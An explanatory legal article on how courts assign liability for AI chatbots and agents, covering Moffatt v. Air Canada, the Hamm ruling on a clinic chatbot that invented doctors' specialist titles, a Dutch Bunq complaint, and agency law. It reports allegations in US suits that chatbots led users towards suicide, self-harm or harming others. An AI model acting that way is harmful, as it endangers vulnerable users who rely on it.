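# How courts and tribunals have assigned liability for what AI chatbots and agents say and do

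## Who can be sued, for what, and what each kind of ruling settles

Liability law for AI systems determines who is legally responsible, and usually who must pay, when a chatbot or another automated system harms someone. Legislatures have written few rules specifically for these cases, so judges mostly apply older law on contracts, careless statements, defective products and discrimination. In a typical dispute, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, in November 2022 that a passenger could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt won most of the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

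### The parties

Air Canada was the deployer in that dispute, the business that uses an AI system with customers, applicants or the public. Moffatt was the user, the person who talks to the system or gives it a task. Often there is also a vendor, which supplies the finished tool, and a developer, which builds the AI model or the product based on it. Moffatt brought a claim only against the airline, which gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

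A dispute may also involve someone who never used the system but is harmed by what it says or does, such as a job applicant whom screening software rejects or a shop owner whom an AI search summary links to a nonexistent lawsuit. *AI meets the gavel*, by the law firm White & Case, describes a newer group of US suits in which plaintiffs allege that a chatbot induced its user to harm someone else.

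One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI builds the models behind ChatGPT and also offers ChatGPT to the public, so it is both developer and deployer. *AI Litigation Roundup*, by the lawyers Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026), describes US litigation as moving from developers towards deployers. Court records suggest a more mixed picture. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) sorted the parties in 559 US federal court opinions into owners of AI systems, businesses or people using them, and people affected by them. In the 86 opinions on consumer protection, affected people sued owners in 46 and those using the systems in 48. In the 22 opinions on discrimination, they sued owners in 7 and those using the systems in 14. The 559 opinions cover far more than AI agents. In 217 of them, AI was only a tool in the lawsuit itself, such as when a party wrote a brief with it, and general-purpose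 chatbots accounted for under 5 percent.

Here, an AI agent is software that uses an AI model to answer people or carry out tasks with some independence. Examples include a website chatbot that answers questions about fares and a program that shops with its user's card, trades on an exchange or drives a car. The difference between answering and acting matters in court because a chatbot usually does harm through what it leads people to believe, while a program that can pay or trade may do harm before anyone has read its output.

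Nobody can sue an AI system, because it is neither a person nor a body that the law treats as one, such as a company. It also has no assets to pay damages. A claimant must therefore show why a particular person or company should be liable for what the system did, and the law offers several ways to do so.

### The routes a claim can take

Contract law covers duties that people agree to, while other duties apply whether they agree or not. Someone who breaks a binding promise owes the other side for the loss, usually even if they were not careless. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes guidance on how English law treats new technology, issued a legal statement on AI. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues limited the statement to unintended harm. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*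 that the drafters expect contracts to settle most liability questions among the companies in an AI supply chain. An injured outsider normally has no contract with any of those companies.

Negligence fills much of that gap. A person is liable in negligence if they owe someone a duty of care, fail to take reasonable care, and so cause harm they could have foreseen. Whittaker reports that, in the taskforce's view, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

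Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. Its main form here is product liability, where the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Under English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI inside a physical product such as a robot, but probably not pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this. US plaintiffs are urging courts to treat chatbots as products. They commonly claim negligence too, so that the case can continue if a judge rejects the product claim.

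Two further kinds of claim concern false statements. Someone who believed a false statement can sue for misrepresentation. To prove negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, the claimant must show that the speaker owed them a duty of care, that the statement was false or misleading, that the speaker made it carelessly, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that they suffered a loss as a result. If someone communicates a damaging falsehood about a person to others, that person can sue for defamation.

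Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords and others to treat people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, age or disability. Some of these laws also cover disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group more than others, but a claim under the US Constitution's equal protection guarantee requires proof of intent to discriminate. Computer-access law forbids entering a computer system without permission, and can apply when an AI agent logs into a website whose owner has told it to stay out.

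The same facts may support several claims. Yu and Hutson found that litigants often plead more than one, either to get past the early stages of the case or because each claim leads to a different remedy.

### Fault and causation

In a negligence claim, fault means taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. A chatbot cannot be careless in this sense, so the question is whether people were. The law firm Freshfields explains in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that the relevant carelessness may lie less in the false output than in human decisions about how to design, test and deploy the system.

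Causation has two parts. The first normally requires the claimant to show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. A traveller who would have bought the same ticket anyway would have failed. This is harder to prove with an opaque system, because nobody may be able to establish what the software would have done if its developer had trained or tested it differently. Whittaker notes that English courts can use other tests in such cases, such as whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage.

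The link must also be close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The taskforce compares an AI company with a knife manufacturer, who knows that criminals can misuse knives but is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. A developer or deployer is similarly unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. But the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from the system's own autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Foreseeability depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the kind of act. An airline may have had good reason to expect that a chatbot would sometimes get fares wrong, even if it could not have expected a particular false sentence.

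A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but still lets them bring evidence on causation and foreseeability, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Under general negligence law, a claimant's own carelessness can also reduce the damages.

### What each stage of a case settles

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which contains the plaintiff's allegations but does not prove them. In November 2026, *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reported a suit by North Carolina parents whose 13-year-old daughter had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with Google's AI. The parents allege that the AI triggered her crisis, and no court has yet tested that claim. Several complaints against the same company can add less support than their number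 suggests. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported large identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers had worked on.

The defendant may then file a motion to dismiss. For this ruling, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. If the judge denies the motion, the claim proceeds. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed wrongful death and product liability claims over a chatbot user's suicide to proceed. The court also declined, at that stage, to treat everything a chatbot produces as protected speech. It did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

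Granting the motion may settle just as little about the harm. Defendants can win because the plaintiff agreed to private arbitration, sued in the wrong place or has no concrete injury. They can also win under Section 230, a US statute that shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over Facebook's recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks. Yu and Hutson point out that the court never decided whether the recommendation algorithm had caused any harm.

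A plaintiff who survives the motion can demand the other side's documents and data through discovery. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how claimants have to justify these requests with facts that only the company holds. The paper cites disputes over TrueAllele, software that analyses DNA evidence, in which courts refused to order disclosure of the source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where a party sought it. Forensic software differs greatly from a customer-service chatbot, but a claimant who wants to examine a company's model faces the same kind of objection.

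A preliminary injunction is a court order that lasts until the case is decided. Judges grant or refuse it largely on their prediction of who will win, which may turn out wrong. White & Case report that a federal court refused to grant one to a company challenging California's law on disclosure of AI training data, which left the law in place for the time being. An injunction can also be the remedy at the end of a case. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ordered an end to a cosmetic clinic chatbot's false claims about the qualifications of the clinic's doctors. As of June 2026, the ruling could still be appealed.

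A final judgment decides the claim between the parties, subject to appeal, and can come without a trial. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment on a defamation claim in May 2025, ruling without a trial because no important facts were in dispute. Ryan and colleagues read the decision narrowly, because the one person who received the false output knew it was fabricated and never passed it on.

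If a US case goes to trial, a jury often decides the disputed facts and the amount of damages. The jury normally gives no reasons for its verdict, so the verdict provides little guidance on the law, even when the award is large. A judge may still reduce the award or order a new trial.

A settlement is a contract that ends the dispute, usually without an admission of liability. Character.AI and Google have made several since January 2026 in suits over harm to chatbot users, so no court will rule in those cases on whether the chatbots were defective. Payment is weak evidence of legal fault, since a defendant may pay to avoid publicity, legal costs or discovery. In a US class action, where a few people sue on behalf of many, a judge must approve the deal, but decides only whether its terms are fair to the absent members.

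### Which rulings other courts must follow

Every final decision binds the parties to it, so Moffatt could enforce the tribunal's order for 812.02 Canadian dollars through the Provincial Court of British Columbia. Lower courts must follow the decisions of higher courts in the same system on the same point of law. For other judges, a decision is at most persuasive, meaning they may adopt its reasoning or ignore it.

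*Moffatt* binds no other court, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal is not bound by its own past decisions. In *Wadler v. The Owners, Strata Plan VR 495* (2021), the tribunal member described them as "not binding" but persuasive. *Moffatt* was also not a demanding test of the law. The member decided the case on written evidence, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada never explained why it should not be responsible for its chatbot. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases to follow. DLA Piper note that neither *Moffatt* nor the Hamm ruling comes from a high-level court, but they see an emerging trend in the two.

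A US federal trial judge's opinion, such as the one in *Garcia*, does not bind other trial judges either. Appeals courts do bind the trial courts below them, but in 2025 Bloomberg Government's *Appellate AI Litigation Explosion Hinges on Three SCOTUS Opinions* counted only 27 federal appellate opinions since 2016 that dealt with AI in a legally relevant way. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, had none. Trial-level decisions rose from 21 in 2020 to 184 in 2024.

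Guidance from outside the courts can also be persuasive. The taskforce's statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The new statement may have more influence because few cases have reached the courts, which 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) gives as a reason for publishing it.

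In the US, too, most AI cases have settled or not got past the early stages. Cen and colleagues found that most AI litigation had yet to reach final judgment, so they had to add older cases about automated decisions to have enough to study. They also found that when courts forced companies to disclose how a system worked, and this revealed clear flaws, the companies often settled. If that pattern is general, the published rulings are a skewed sample, because the claims with the most damaging evidence are among the most likely to settle before a ruling.

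## False answers given to customers

The companies in *Moffatt* and the Hamm case both lost after their chatbots gave false information about their services, but under different laws. Moffatt recovered money for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to find that Air Canada was careless and that Moffatt lost money by believing the answer. In Hamm, a consumer association sued over a misleading commercial practice, which means conduct by a business that is likely to deceive consumers and influence what they buy. The association did not have to show that any customer had lost anything.

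### Whose statement it was

Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot's answer about the 90 days also covered customers who had "already travelled". The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to Air Canada's "Bereavement travel" page, which set out the contrary policy. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later. Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way. The Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no evidence that this employee had mentioned applying for the fare later.

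Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the words "negligent misrepresentation", but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one and applied the five-part test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada.

The tribunal dealt with the first part, the duty of care, in one sentence. Because Air Canada was selling a service and Moffatt was a consumer, the airline had to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate and not misleading. This duty would be much harder to establish in a claim against the company that built a chatbot. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway* (2024), a commentary on the case, points out that the customer has no contract with that company, and that Ontario courts had not yet decided whether such a company owes any duty to its customers' customers.

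The second part, a false or misleading statement, was also easy to establish. In February 2023, after Moffatt had emailed a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The parties still disputed whether the statement was Air Canada's. The airline argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity has since been repeated as the airline's own, though it was Rivers's interpretation of a vaguer argument. Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have excused it for what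 its human staff told customers, which ordinary rules on vicarious liability do not allow.

Rivers answered that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether a customer found it on a static page or through a chatbot. Lawyers who criticised other parts of the decision mostly accepted this one. In the email discussion among private-law specialists that Hedley started, Kelvin Low wrote that a business may use any technology it likes, predictable or random, to make representations, but should expect to be liable if they turn out to be false. The barrister Matthew Hoyle saw no difference between a chatbot that gives wrong answers and an FAQ page that displays wrong information because of a software error. Hoyle added that even if the chatbot were a separate person, the airline had made it look authorised to answer customers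 by putting it on its website for that purpose.

Barry Allan, a legal academic in the same Hedley thread, wondered whether the airline had taken its argument from defamation cases, where some courts had held that Google was not responsible for search results it produced without human intervention. If so, nobody developed the point before the tribunal.

### Whether Air Canada was careless

The comparison with a static page works well for deciding whose statement it was, but much less well for judging lack of care, the third part of the test. A colleague can proofread a static page, but nobody reads a chatbot's answers before the customer does, so a company has to take care in designing, testing and monitoring the chatbot. The tribunal heard nothing about any of these.

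Rivers nevertheless found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", because the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Both points are good reasons to think that Moffatt behaved sensibly, but they show little about how Air Canada behaved.

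The Canadian technology lawyer Sookman finds this gap in the decision unfortunate. Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong without being negligent, and Sookman expects courts and tribunals to examine that kind of evidence closely in later cases. DLA Piper read *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling together as courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. *Moffatt* does not impose strict liability in law, because the claimant still has to prove carelessness on the balance of probabilities. But the difference is small for a company that offers no evidence, if the tribunal is willing to infer carelessness from a wrong answer and the company's silence about how it came about.

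The finding may still have been correct. An airline can expect questions about bereavement fares, and the chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer, so a single test question might have exposed the conflict. The representative's admission came almost three months after Moffatt bought the tickets, so it cannot show what the airline should have known earlier.

The evidence was thin partly because of the forum. Paul Daly noted in the Hedley discussion that parties before this tribunal are generally not allowed to have lawyers represent them, which would explain why an employee appeared for a large airline. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway* asks whether the two sides would have presented more evidence if more than about C$900 had been at stake.

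The Air Canada decision may also be of limited use for cases about generative AI. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, reports that, according to an Air Canada spokesperson, the airline developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. Sookman then added a note to the earlier commentary saying that, if this is accurate, the decision confirms long-standing law on programmed computers and offers no insight into AI-powered chatbots. That law includes *Century 21 v. Rogers*, a British Columbia ruling that a company does not avoid liability by automating an act. The caveat matters most for carelessness. If someone at Air Canada or its supplier wrote the chatbot's replies in advance, a person wrote or approved the false sentence, which makes carelessness easier to infer than when a model composes the sentence on the spot.

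### Reliance, terms and the award

Rivers accepted that Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable, because Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the website was accurate and another was not. Sookman told National Magazine that reliance might not be reasonable if the customer knew that an AI system was replying and that such systems make mistakes. Many companies say so in their website terms. Air Canada does not appear to have relied on such a disclaimer, so the tribunal did not consider whether one would have worked.

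The airline relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but it described the terms without filing them. Rivers held that a sophisticated litigant should know to file them and rejected the contractual defence as unproven. Even filing the terms might not have saved the airline. Jack Enman-Beech, another participant in the Hedley discussion, identified the likely provision as rule 110D and thought Moffatt could have argued, under the Canadian case *Tilden Rent-A-Car v. Clendenning*, that fine print contradicting the chatbot's express answer never became part of the contract. Hoyle thought an English court would probably find such a term unfair under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, because it would let a trader give customers false information without consequences.

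Rivers measured the last part, loss, as the price paid minus the market value of the fare, to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation. Air Canada offered no figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers assumed that any figure it had would not have helped it and used the C$380 that Moffatt remembered from the telephone call. The airline also wanted credit for a C$200 coupon, but Rivers gave it none because it could not show that Moffatt had accepted the coupon.

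The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest up to the decision and C$125 in tribunal fees. Two arithmetic errors made the damages C$20 too low. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which total C$1,640.36, not the C$1,630.36 in the decision. The reduced outbound fare with charges and tax should be C$464.23, not C$474.23. Using the tribunal's own components, the correct difference is C$670.88. Rivers had also wrongly reduced Moffatt's claimed difference of C$880.36 by C$10.

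Moffatt therefore received roughly what he would have received if the chatbot's answer had been true. This looks like enforcing a promise, as contract law does. On Enman-Beech's account, the award also fits misrepresentation, because the false answer led Moffatt to buy the tickets without first applying for the lower fare.

### The clinic in Hamm

The Hamm case (I-4 UKl 3/25) involved the newer technology, an AI chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen that sells minimally invasive beauty treatments. Aesthetify's two managing directors practise there as doctors and appear in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 the chatbot answered three questions about them. Asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes. Asked which specialist title they held, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, and in a third answer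 it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. In Germany a specialist (*Facharzt*) is a doctor who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination. Neither director had done so, and the second and third titles do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

A week later the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen sent Aesthetify a warning letter asking for €260 in costs and a signed undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements recurred. The company switched the chatbot off at once, then had it changed. A new instruction in the chatbot's standing prompt required a neutral reply to any question containing the word *Facharzt*, and a keyword filter removed that word from the output. The company called the answers a regrettable technical oversight. It neither signed nor paid, and the association sued.

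German unfair-competition law forbids misleading commercial acts, including false claims about a trader's qualifications, if they could lead consumers to make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. Registered consumer associations can sue to stop such acts, and these suits start in a higher regional court. The judgment of 12 May 2026 is therefore a first-instance decision, although higher regional courts usually hear appeals.

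Aesthetify's main defence was that the answers were not its own conduct. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind any particular sentence, and that no one could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the error. The association said it could not know whether the chatbot was autonomous in this sense. The judges assumed that it was and still attributed the answers to the company. According to *A chatbot gone astray*, a summary by the German law firm Härting, they treated the answers as the company's own conduct.

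The Hamm judges reasoned that a business can act through software. They relied on a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about an online generator that assembled contracts from customers' entries. That court had treated the company behind the generator as the one acting, even though no human took part in producing an individual contract. Unlike the answers from Aesthetify's chatbot, the generator's text blocks had been written by people beforehand. The Hamm judges thought this made no difference, because both programs handled each request without human involvement and people had decided to use each program in that form.

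The comparison with the generator works better for attributing the output to the company than for showing that the company could predict it. The generator's operator could read every text block before launch, but Aesthetify could not read its answers before they were generated. This difference would be a serious objection if liability required carelessness, but the association's claim did not depend on it, so the judges could pass over the objection quickly.

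The judges also reasoned that Aesthetify had "decisive influence" on how the chatbot communicated because it had no trouble stopping the false answers once it received the complaint. This is the weaker part of their argument. Blocking one word after somebody has pointed out a problem takes much less control than preventing problems nobody has noticed, and the filter doesn't make the chatbot's other answers true. But the judges also relied on a general rule that an operator is responsible for a chatbot's statements because it sets the system going and has sufficient influence over it.

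Aesthetify next argued that it had breached no duty to check. A contractor, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, and Aesthetify said the training used only website texts and frequently asked questions. The association agreed that these texts contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. Aesthetify argued that a sensible business would therefore have seen no reason for precautions. The judges in Hamm replied that such duties apply to businesses that create a risk of other people breaking the law, such as the operator of an online marketplace where others sell. The chatbot was not another person, so the breach was the company's own. Aesthetify also relied on a 2013 ruling about a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, in which liability had depended on a duty to check. The judges rejected this argument because courts no longer apply that form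 of liability in unfair-competition law. Allan had suspected that the same search-engine analogy was behind Air Canada's defence.

In case they were wrong about this, the judges also found that the company had not taken enough care. People considering cosmetic procedures take a particular interest in a doctor's specialist title, partly because the media have reported on botched operations for years. Aesthetify advertised the titles that some of its other doctors held. It should therefore have expected questions about the directors and realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. The company later fixed the problem easily, so it could reasonably have done so before launch. Any carelessness by the contractor also counted against Aesthetify.

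### Whether the public knows that AI makes mistakes

Aesthetify's last argument was that the answers could not have influenced anyone's decision. It said consumers know that AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctor's profile on the website, which was correct. The judges held that general experience does not support this claim. They thought many consumers place particular trust in a computer-generated answer because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. They added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot to talk to customers if it believed they distrusted chatbots.

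The point about the company's own motives is shrewd, but the judges cited no surveys for their claim about public trust, which may become less true as people gain experience with chatbots. Rivers reached a similar result in *Moffatt* on the simpler ground that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. That reasoning does not depend on what the public thinks of AI, but it would not cover a customer whom the chatbot had plainly warned to check the answer. Neither decision dealt with such a warning.

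The court ordered Aesthetify to stop using the three descriptions of its directors and to pay the €260 with interest, plus the costs of the lawsuit. The defendant was the company, although DLA Piper describes the two doctors as responsible for what the chatbot says. The order mentions the directors because they would serve any custody for breaking it. A court can fine the company up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, or detain the directors for up to six months, and for up to two years in total if breaches recur.

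Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, called the judgment a landmark on the attribution of AI statements. The court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. According to DLA Piper, it did so because the question was new. CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), still listed the judgment as not final in July 2026.

### A customer who lost

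Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, ruled in March 2026 against a customer of the bank Bunq who lived in Spain. In May 2025 she wanted to stop a dubious company from collecting a direct debit. Bunq's chatbot suggested blocking the company or moving her balance to her savings account. She moved the money, then reached the savings account's limit of two withdrawals a month in May, June and July, and could not use all of it until 1 August. She claimed €8,159.66, mostly for distress and for what she called misleading commercial practices.

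Kifid relied on the chat log, which showed that right after suggesting the transfer, the chatbot told the customer she had two withdrawals left that month. Kifid held that if she did not understand the limit at that moment, the risk was hers. The log also showed that the bank later explained the limit again and offered her ways to access the money sooner. Kifid therefore found no incorrect or incomplete advice and awarded nothing. It did uphold a separate complaint about her request for information on automated decision-making, because Bunq had not shown that it gave her a substantive reply in time.

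Neither side appears to have disputed that the chatbot's words were the bank's. The committee treated the chatbot's suggestion as the bank's advice and its remark about withdrawals as the bank's warning. Attributing a chatbot's words to its deployer can therefore help the deployer as well as hurt it. The committee was fairly generous to Bunq in counting the remark as a warning, since telling a customer how many withdrawals are left is a much weaker warning than telling her plainly that she might be unable to reach the money she lived on. It also did not discuss whether the suggestion suited a customer with no other account for payments in Spain.

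All three cases depended on a record of the conversation: Moffatt's screenshot, the copy of the answers attached to the German claim, and the log in the Dutch file. A customer who kept no record would have to rely on the company's records, or on a tribunal willing to hold missing records against the company, as Rivers did over the missing fare.

According to DLA Piper, no comparable US case appeared to have been decided by June 2026. The firm sees the closest parallels in recent actions alleging that a chatbot's output amounted to practising medicine or law without a licence. Those actions are poor guides to cases about false fares or job titles, because even an accurate answer can be unlicensed practice.

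### Whether a careful deployer would still lose

| | *Moffatt* | Hamm |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The customer who received the answer | A registered consumer association |
| Customer's loss | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Deployer's carelessness | Necessary | Unnecessary for the order, but necessary for a later fine |
| Effect of a correct page elsewhere on the website | None, because customers need not double-check | None, because consumers tend to trust the answer |
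| Result | C$812.02 | An order to stop, and €260 |

Under the law applied in *Moffatt*, a careful deployer should win, but it would have to show that it had tested the chatbot on the questions customers were likely to ask, monitored its answers and corrected errors promptly. No court has yet said how much of this is enough. In National Magazine, Sookman asked whether following established standards would rule out negligence, and left the question open. If it would, a customer misled by a well-run chatbot would bear the loss unless contract law treated the answer as a promise.

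The same deployer would lose in Hamm, because care plays no part in the court's main reasoning. A deployer that receives a warning letter can usually avoid an order by signing the undertaking. German courts presume from one breach that another may follow, and normally only such a promise removes the presumption. Aesthetify's repair of its chatbot did not remove it. Signing is risky for a company that cannot fully predict its system's answers, because it then owes a penalty if the statement reappears. A company that refuses to sign and loses in court faces a fine only for a culpable breach of the order, so evidence of careful filtering and testing would matter at that stage.

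The Hamm judges did not decide whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with leading questions, because the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral. The same issue would arise in a negligence claim as a question of reliance, since a customer who has coaxed an answer out of a chatbot has less reason to believe it.

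## Whether software can be an agent in law

Air Canada's defence in *Moffatt* grouped its chatbot with its human agents and staff. The law has detailed rules on when a business is responsible for what such people do, and someone harmed by an AI agent might try to use those rules. They would argue that a principal is responsible for what its legal agent does, that an AI agent acts for its deployer, and that the deployer is therefore responsible for what the AI agent does.

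The conclusion is often right, but the premises do not establish it. Principals are liable for their legal agents only within limits, and software does not act for anyone in the sense agency law requires. This matters most when a deployer has taken reasonable care and its AI agent causes harm anyway. An employer has to pay for a careless employee's mistakes at work, even if it chose and trained that person well. Lawyers disagree about whether a careful deployer should have to pay for harm its software causes in the same way.

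### When a principal answers for a legal agent

For contracts, the question is whether the legal agent had authority. The main US reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges. It says legal agents have actual authority if they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to act as they do (reprinted in Open Casebook, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*). Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although two others charge $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned the price, but the assistant probably had authority because the choice was reasonable.

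Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may also be bound if something it did led an outsider to reasonably believe that the legal agent had authority. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* contrasts two US cases. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, from 1917, a record company sent a legal agent to hire singers for recitals. The company had authorised only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but the legal agent promised unconditional fees, which were standard in the trade. The company had to honour them because the singers had no reason to suspect the limit. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, from 2006, a man bought scrap railcars using an email address with Recovery Express's domain name, and his payment of $115,757.36 bounced. The seller could not recover the money from Recovery Express, because an email address alone does not show that its holder may buy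 railcars for the company.

Negligence and other civil wrongs follow different rules. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, but not for those committed while off on private business, which lawyers call a "frolic". Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* illustrates the boundary with a worker hired to move furniture who stops to buy packing tape and a lottery ticket and hits someone's car during the stop. Each side would have an argument, because only the tape was for the job.

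*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the Restatement's general rule that a principal is liable for a legal agent's wrong if the principal authorised or later approved it. The principal is also liable for its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the legal agent. Even if a judge accepted an AI agent as a legal agent, the deployer would not automatically be liable for everything the AI agent did.

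### Why software does not qualify

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a computer program cannot be either party because it is not a person. A person in this sense is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe obligations, including companies and governments.

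A child with minimal physical and mental ability can be a legal agent, and can even commit an adult to a contract that would not bind the child, so a lack of intelligence does not rule software out. But a child, unlike software, can consent to the role or refuse it. Legal agents also owe their principals duties of loyalty and care, and may have to hand over money if they break them. Principals must reimburse their agents' expenses and cover certain legal costs. These rules have no practical meaning for a program that owns nothing and cannot sue or be sued.

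DeMott therefore treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, agency law treats the user as it would after any other equipment failure. The user cannot compare the malfunction to an employee's frolic. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by nearly all US states, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but its official commentary likewise describes such a program as a machine and a tool.

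The comparison with a fax machine was easier to accept in 2006 than it is now that software, unlike a fax machine, can decide how to carry out an instruction. The Restatement's comment on computer programs calls them instruments of their users "at present", and Kolt argues that this wording leaves room for a different rule as technology advances. Kolt also points out that the comment cites only one article in support and ignores earlier work that opposes its view. Some scholars have argued that agency law suits software well, because it already deals with people who use discretion and depart from instructions. Others think that applying it to software would complicate cases unnecessarily.

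One proposed compromise is to apply more of agency law as software becomes more autonomous. This would not answer DeMott's objection, because autonomy does not make something a legal person. A legislature or court would have to grant that status. Solum discussed the possibility in 1992, and Goldstein and Salib have more recently argued for AI rights. Companies have legal personality, and maritime law sometimes makes a ship itself liable, though a ship cannot appoint a legal agent.

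The ship is a useful comparison because claimants can have it seized and sold. A liable AI agent would need assets or insurance to pay a judgment. If its liability replaced the deployer's, the deployer could give a risky system little money and leave victims unpaid.

### What the UK taskforce concluded

English law also starts from the position that software is not a person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final legal statement, published on 7 July 2026, defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and concludes that AI has no legal personality. The statement does not bind courts, and it does not cover how AI systems form contracts. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a company can be vicariously liable only for the wrong of another person, so it cannot be vicariously liable for its software. It can still be vicariously liable for an employee who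 uses the software carelessly.

The claimant must therefore usually find a person or company that was careless. If there is none, and neither a contract nor a strict liability rule applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to the statement as quoted by Freshfields, and the claimant bears the loss.

The final version adds an exception for non-delegable duties, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work or a hospital's duty to its patients. A person or organisation cannot escape these duties by giving the work to someone else. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer.

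The scope of this exception is uncertain. Whittaker, who served on the expert group behind the statement, says it prevents the trust from blaming the developer for a defect. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives a broader account, in which the trust is likely to be liable whenever AI causes harm that the trust had a duty to prevent. The two accounts could lead to different results if a carefully built tool made a mistake that nobody could reasonably have avoided. English courts have generally treated a non-delegable duty as a duty to ensure that others take care, which favours Whittaker's narrower reading.

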